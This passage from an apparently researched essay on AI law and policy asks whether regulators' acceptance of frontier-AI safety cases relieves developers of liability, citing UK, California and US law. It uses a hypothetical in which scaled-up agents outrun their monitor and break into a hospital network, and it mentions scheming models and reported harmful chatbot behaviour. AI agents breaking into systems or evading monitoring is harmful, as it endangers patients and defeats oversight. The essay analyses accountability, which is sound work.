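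Barrett and colleagues faced a more basic problem when they reviewed DeepMind's safety case, which claimed that its model could not cause "severe harm" but did not define the term. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Developers and reviewers should not have to create the standard between them, because a court could then find it hard to separate the standard from the review.

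California's experts want the state to set baseline standards, which would help, but they also want licensed verifiers to turn those standards into testing procedures. If the state's standard is "adequate containment" and a verifier tests for five kinds of escape, developers will prepare for those five. A court could still demand more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for lacking radio receivers that few tugs then carried. But the judges in that case could point to an obvious, cheap device, and a jury considering an AI accident may have only conflicting expert testimony.

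### When no duty lies beneath the finding

The most serious objection to copying acceptance concerns the general duty. Suppose a new law's only rule is that no developer may release a frontier model until a reviewer has approved it. A developer submits a safety case for a model that works as a software agent. In it, the developer states that it will run at most 1,000 agents at once and that a monitor will read everything they do. The reviewer approves the model. Three months later the developer is running 20,000 agents, the monitor can read only one action in 20, and some of the agents break into a hospital's computers. The attack delays a patient's surgery, and she dies.

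Under that law alone, the developer has done nothing wrong, because it only had to obtain approval and it did. The reviewer's criteria fully define "safe enough", so a developer that meets them has discharged its responsibility. An engineer who noticed that the monitor was falling behind could not truthfully tell her managers that they were breaking the law. An offshore operator in the same position would have to reduce the risk whether or not its safety case mentioned it.

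Offshore operators remain responsible after a regulator accepts their safety case because the law had already placed that duty on them. A legislature that provides for acceptance without imposing the duty on operators may accidentally transfer responsibility away from them. The first version of California's SB 813 would have done this deliberately, through what Pillsbury called a "certification shield".

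### What negligence and product liability law supply

Real laws operate alongside other laws, though. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, enacted in 1872, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The patient's family could sue, and approval would not decide the case. The American Law Institute's restatements of negligence and product liability law, which many judges follow, treat compliance with safety regulation as evidence that does not rule out liability.

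Lawyers are already using ordinary law against AI developers. OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, and eight states have sued it over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. Lawsuits don't prove wrongdoing, but so many of them are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have no legal duty to anyone.

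Some states give official approval more weight. In Texas, a court must presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if a federal agency approved the product for sale after fully considering its risks and benefits. The claimant can overcome the presumption by showing that the agency's standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information. If Congress created a federal approval process for AI models, and courts treated the models as products, developers might gain this protection even though Congress never voted for it.

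Ordinary liability also leaves gaps that the British general duties fill. A negligence claim requires an injured claimant, whereas a British prosecutor can charge an employer for exposing people to a risk, even if nobody was hurt. If the agents had moved through the hospital's network and done no damage, nobody would have had much of a claim. Financial losses are also harder to recover than physical ones. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income after a huge leak from a gas storage field. A break-in by AI agents could likewise cost thousands of firms money without injuring anyone. Liability also gives a company less reason to prevent a catastrophe if the company could not pay for the damage.

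Product liability does not always require proof of carelessness, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. But product liability generally covers products that a company has supplied to someone, so it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

California's Attorney General is trying to fill part of this gap. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint says that companies developing AI models "bear the responsibility" of doing so safely, like any business. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that he summarised the rule at his press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit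 singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

The unfair competition claim relies heavily on what OpenAI told the public about its testing, so a company that had promised less might avoid liability. A nuisance ruling would come closer to a general duty, because a court can order a defendant to remove a hazard before it injures anyone. American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned one against an opioid manufacturer.

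An approval law could weaken nuisance claims against AI developers. Under section 3482 of California's Civil Code, nothing done under "the express authority of a statute" counts as a nuisance. California courts read that provision narrowly, but a law that expressly authorised approved developers to run dangerous tests would give those developers an argument they lack today.

The missing-duty argument is therefore wrong as a general account of what happens after somebody gets hurt. It is much stronger for the months before an injury, when engineers are deciding whether to fix the monitor and there is not yet an injured person who could sue. During that period, a reviewer's finding could easily be the only specific standard a developer has to meet.

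### Whether a statute can supply the duty

A legislature can enact the duty along with the review. It could adapt section 3 of the 1974 Act and require developers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way they train, test and release models does not expose people to serious harm. Britain hardly needs a new law for this, because section 3 already covers every employer, presumably including Google DeepMind in London. However, section 3 protects only health and safety, and no prosecutor seems to have used it against an AI developer. In the United States, the federal general duty clause protects only an employer's own workers.

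In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and a senior Democratic senator published a framework for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Institute for Security and Technology's framework uses liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for its other obligations.

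The reply is right, but it does not remove the difficulty. To apply a duty to do what is reasonably practicable, judges must decide which measures it requires. In a young field, they will look for the answer in the most authoritative document available, which may well be the reviewer's criteria. The developer would then still formally have the duty, but in most cases could meet it by satisfying the reviewer.

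Lawmakers could resist this by copying section 40 as well, which makes the defendant prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A developer would then have to explain why it let the monitor fall behind, and pointing to the approval would not be enough. But experts disagree so widely about AI that the party with the burden of proof would often lose, and developers could fairly complain that this was close to liability without fault.

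### Who should review, and who stays responsible

The proposals of 2024 mostly described what an AI safety case should contain. No frontier company had published a safety case when *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* appeared in January 2025. DeepMind published its scheming case later that year, which gave reviewers a published case to criticise.

AI developers currently usually decide for themselves whether their safety cases are acceptable. DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows external deployments and large internal ones only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the case adequate. Under this arrangement, responsibility cannot shift to a regulator, but the developer also doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company.

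*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving gradually to binding approval. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually need approval for particular runs, as some biological experiments and rocket launches do now. A run would not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough. Binding approval deals best with a reckless developer, but it also produces a regulator's finding that the risks were acceptable, which is the evidence that would most help a developer defend itself before a jury.

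Other researchers want outside scrutiny that doesn't end in approval. Barrett and colleagues think the developer should write the safety case and take responsibility for it, while outsiders try to show that the system is unsafe. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a very skilled human to do severe harm. Barrett's team offered a counter-example, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. A developer can use an objection like that to improve its argument, but it is hard to see how it could cite one in its defence.

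*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a more modest check of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The reviewer need not say whether the framework is good enough, so the finding should carry less weight in court. But the review would not detect that a framework was inadequate from the start.

The sceptics think these distinctions will disappear once people other than the reviewer start using a finding. The Business Software Alliance warned of this about California's auditors, and HSE has observed that people increasingly rely on regulators for reassurance about the companies they regulate. The best recent evidence comes from lawyers' advice on SB 813, whose clause on lawsuits gives an audit only limited weight. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* tells companies that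 an audit may give them some protection if somebody sues, though it concedes that the clause's exact meaning is unclear. It also advises investors to look at a company's audit record, which is sensible advice and shows how a carefully limited finding acquires commercial value. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, has continued to argue that audits should carry more legal weight. In Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, its representative proposes that verification should earn a presumption that the developer met a heightened standard of care.

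Researchers also disagree about who should employ the reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours independent firms or non-profits that do not depend heavily on any one client. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's experts suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, with so few developers, government reviewers might be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. That seems right for the next few years, if governments can hire the reviewers. But government review would also make the finding look more official, which is what the sceptics worry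 about.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) questions whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. If they do not, a regulator that accepts one would be lending its authority to a document that may soon be out of date.

### Two wordings of one finding

In the earlier imaginary case of a developer with 20,000 agents, the reviewer might have written "we approve this model for release" or "the described measures are likely to be adequate if carried out". The second statement is close to how HSE describes acceptance.

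| Sense of responsibility | "We approve this model for release" | "The described measures are likely to be adequate if carried out" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | If approval is all the law requires, the developer has met its duty | The developer should carry out the measures, but only a statute can make that compulsory |
| Criminal liability | The developer can argue that an official told it the release was lawful | The finding concerned 1,000 agents under a full monitor, so it gives no cover to 20,000 |
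| Civil liability | Useful evidence, and it might bring in a presumption like the one in Texas | Evidence that the plan was reasonable, but the developer abandoned the plan |
| Answerability | The reviewer has to explain why it let the model out | The reviewer has to explain why it believed the plan, and the developer why it changed it |
| Vigilance | Staff may think that the whole model has passed | Staff have a reason to check the monitor, provided they know about the condition |

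The entry on criminal liability matters more in the United States than in Britain. In *Cox v Louisiana* (1965), police had told demonstrators that they could protest across the street from a courthouse, and the state then prosecuted them for picketing near it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because letting it stand would have allowed a kind of entrapment. A developer with explicit official approval could try the same argument.

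The conditional wording protects the reviewer much less if the developer keeps its promises. Suppose the developer never runs more than 1,000 agents and the monitor reads everything, but the attack succeeds because the monitor fails to recognise it. The developer can then point out that it met the "if carried out" condition and that the reviewer was wrong to judge the monitor likely to be adequate.

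The wording of a regulator's acceptance may affect vigilance less than lawyers hope, since people in the oil industry call accepted safety cases "approved" anyway. A reviewer could test this cheaply by giving engineers the same safety case with planted errors, telling half of them that a regulator has approved the model and the other half that the measures are likely to be adequate if carried out, and counting the errors each group finds.

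### Design choices and what they cost

*Publishing what the reviewer did not examine.* Audit reports under California's AB 1405 must describe the audit's limitations. A good description would list particular gaps. Barrett and colleagues, for instance, could not tell whether DeepMind's "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's 185,000 employees. Staff who read that would know that nobody had checked the wider use. An attacker would know it too, and a developer might use the list to see where it could safely cut corners. Reviewers could give the full list to the developer and the regulator and publish a shorter one.

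A regulator's findings should lapse when stated changes occur. An approval for 1,000 agents, for instance, should end before the developer starts the 1,001st. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, partly because developers are working to add some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. For example, a model that understands its own situation better is more useful but also more able to scheme. Lapses would cause delays. A team that needs three months for a review can finish four a year, so a developer that triggered a lapse every month would soon be either running mostly unreviewed systems or waiting. The triggers also have to exclude urgent security fixes, or companies will postpone those fixes.

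For the duty holder principle to work for AI, reviewers must not help draft the safety case. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a strict boundary between assurance and consulting, and AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. A reviewer who suggested a monitor is unlikely to look hard for its faults. But keeping reviewers at a distance wastes effort. Barrett's team spent part of its four person-months reconstructing risk analyses that it could have asked for, and thought that closer contact would have let it reject the case early and request what was missing. Reviewers can ask questions freely without supplying the answers. Finding reviewers with no stake in the outcome will be harder, since many experts own shares in frontier companies.

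If a named executive has to sign the statement that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the company cannot easily say it thought the reviewer was handling them. Similarly, under section 37 of Britain's 1974 Act, a director can be guilty alongside the company if its offence is due to his consent, connivance or neglect. But the signature may make everyone else less careful, as the Robens committee feared compulsory safety officers would. It also conflicts with the no-blame culture that Barrett and colleagues recommend, because engineers may hesitate to bring bad news to someone who could be prosecuted for knowing it. Punishing false statements, but sparing those who report problems promptly, would reduce that risk.

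A statute could provide that a favourable finding from a reviewer does not discharge any of the developer's duties to the public. SB 813 does not go this far, since a jury may count an audit in the developer's favour. Such a clause would remove one of the developer's reasons to volunteer for review, so it works best where review is compulsory. It would also need an exception for a developer that caused harm by doing what a reviewer had ordered.

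In the United States, federal law could override a state clause declaring that review is no defence, so the clause would have to be in federal law as well, or at least survive it. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, may override only state AI laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither description mentions ordinary injury claims, but a single clause in a federal statute on medical devices protected Medtronic from one.
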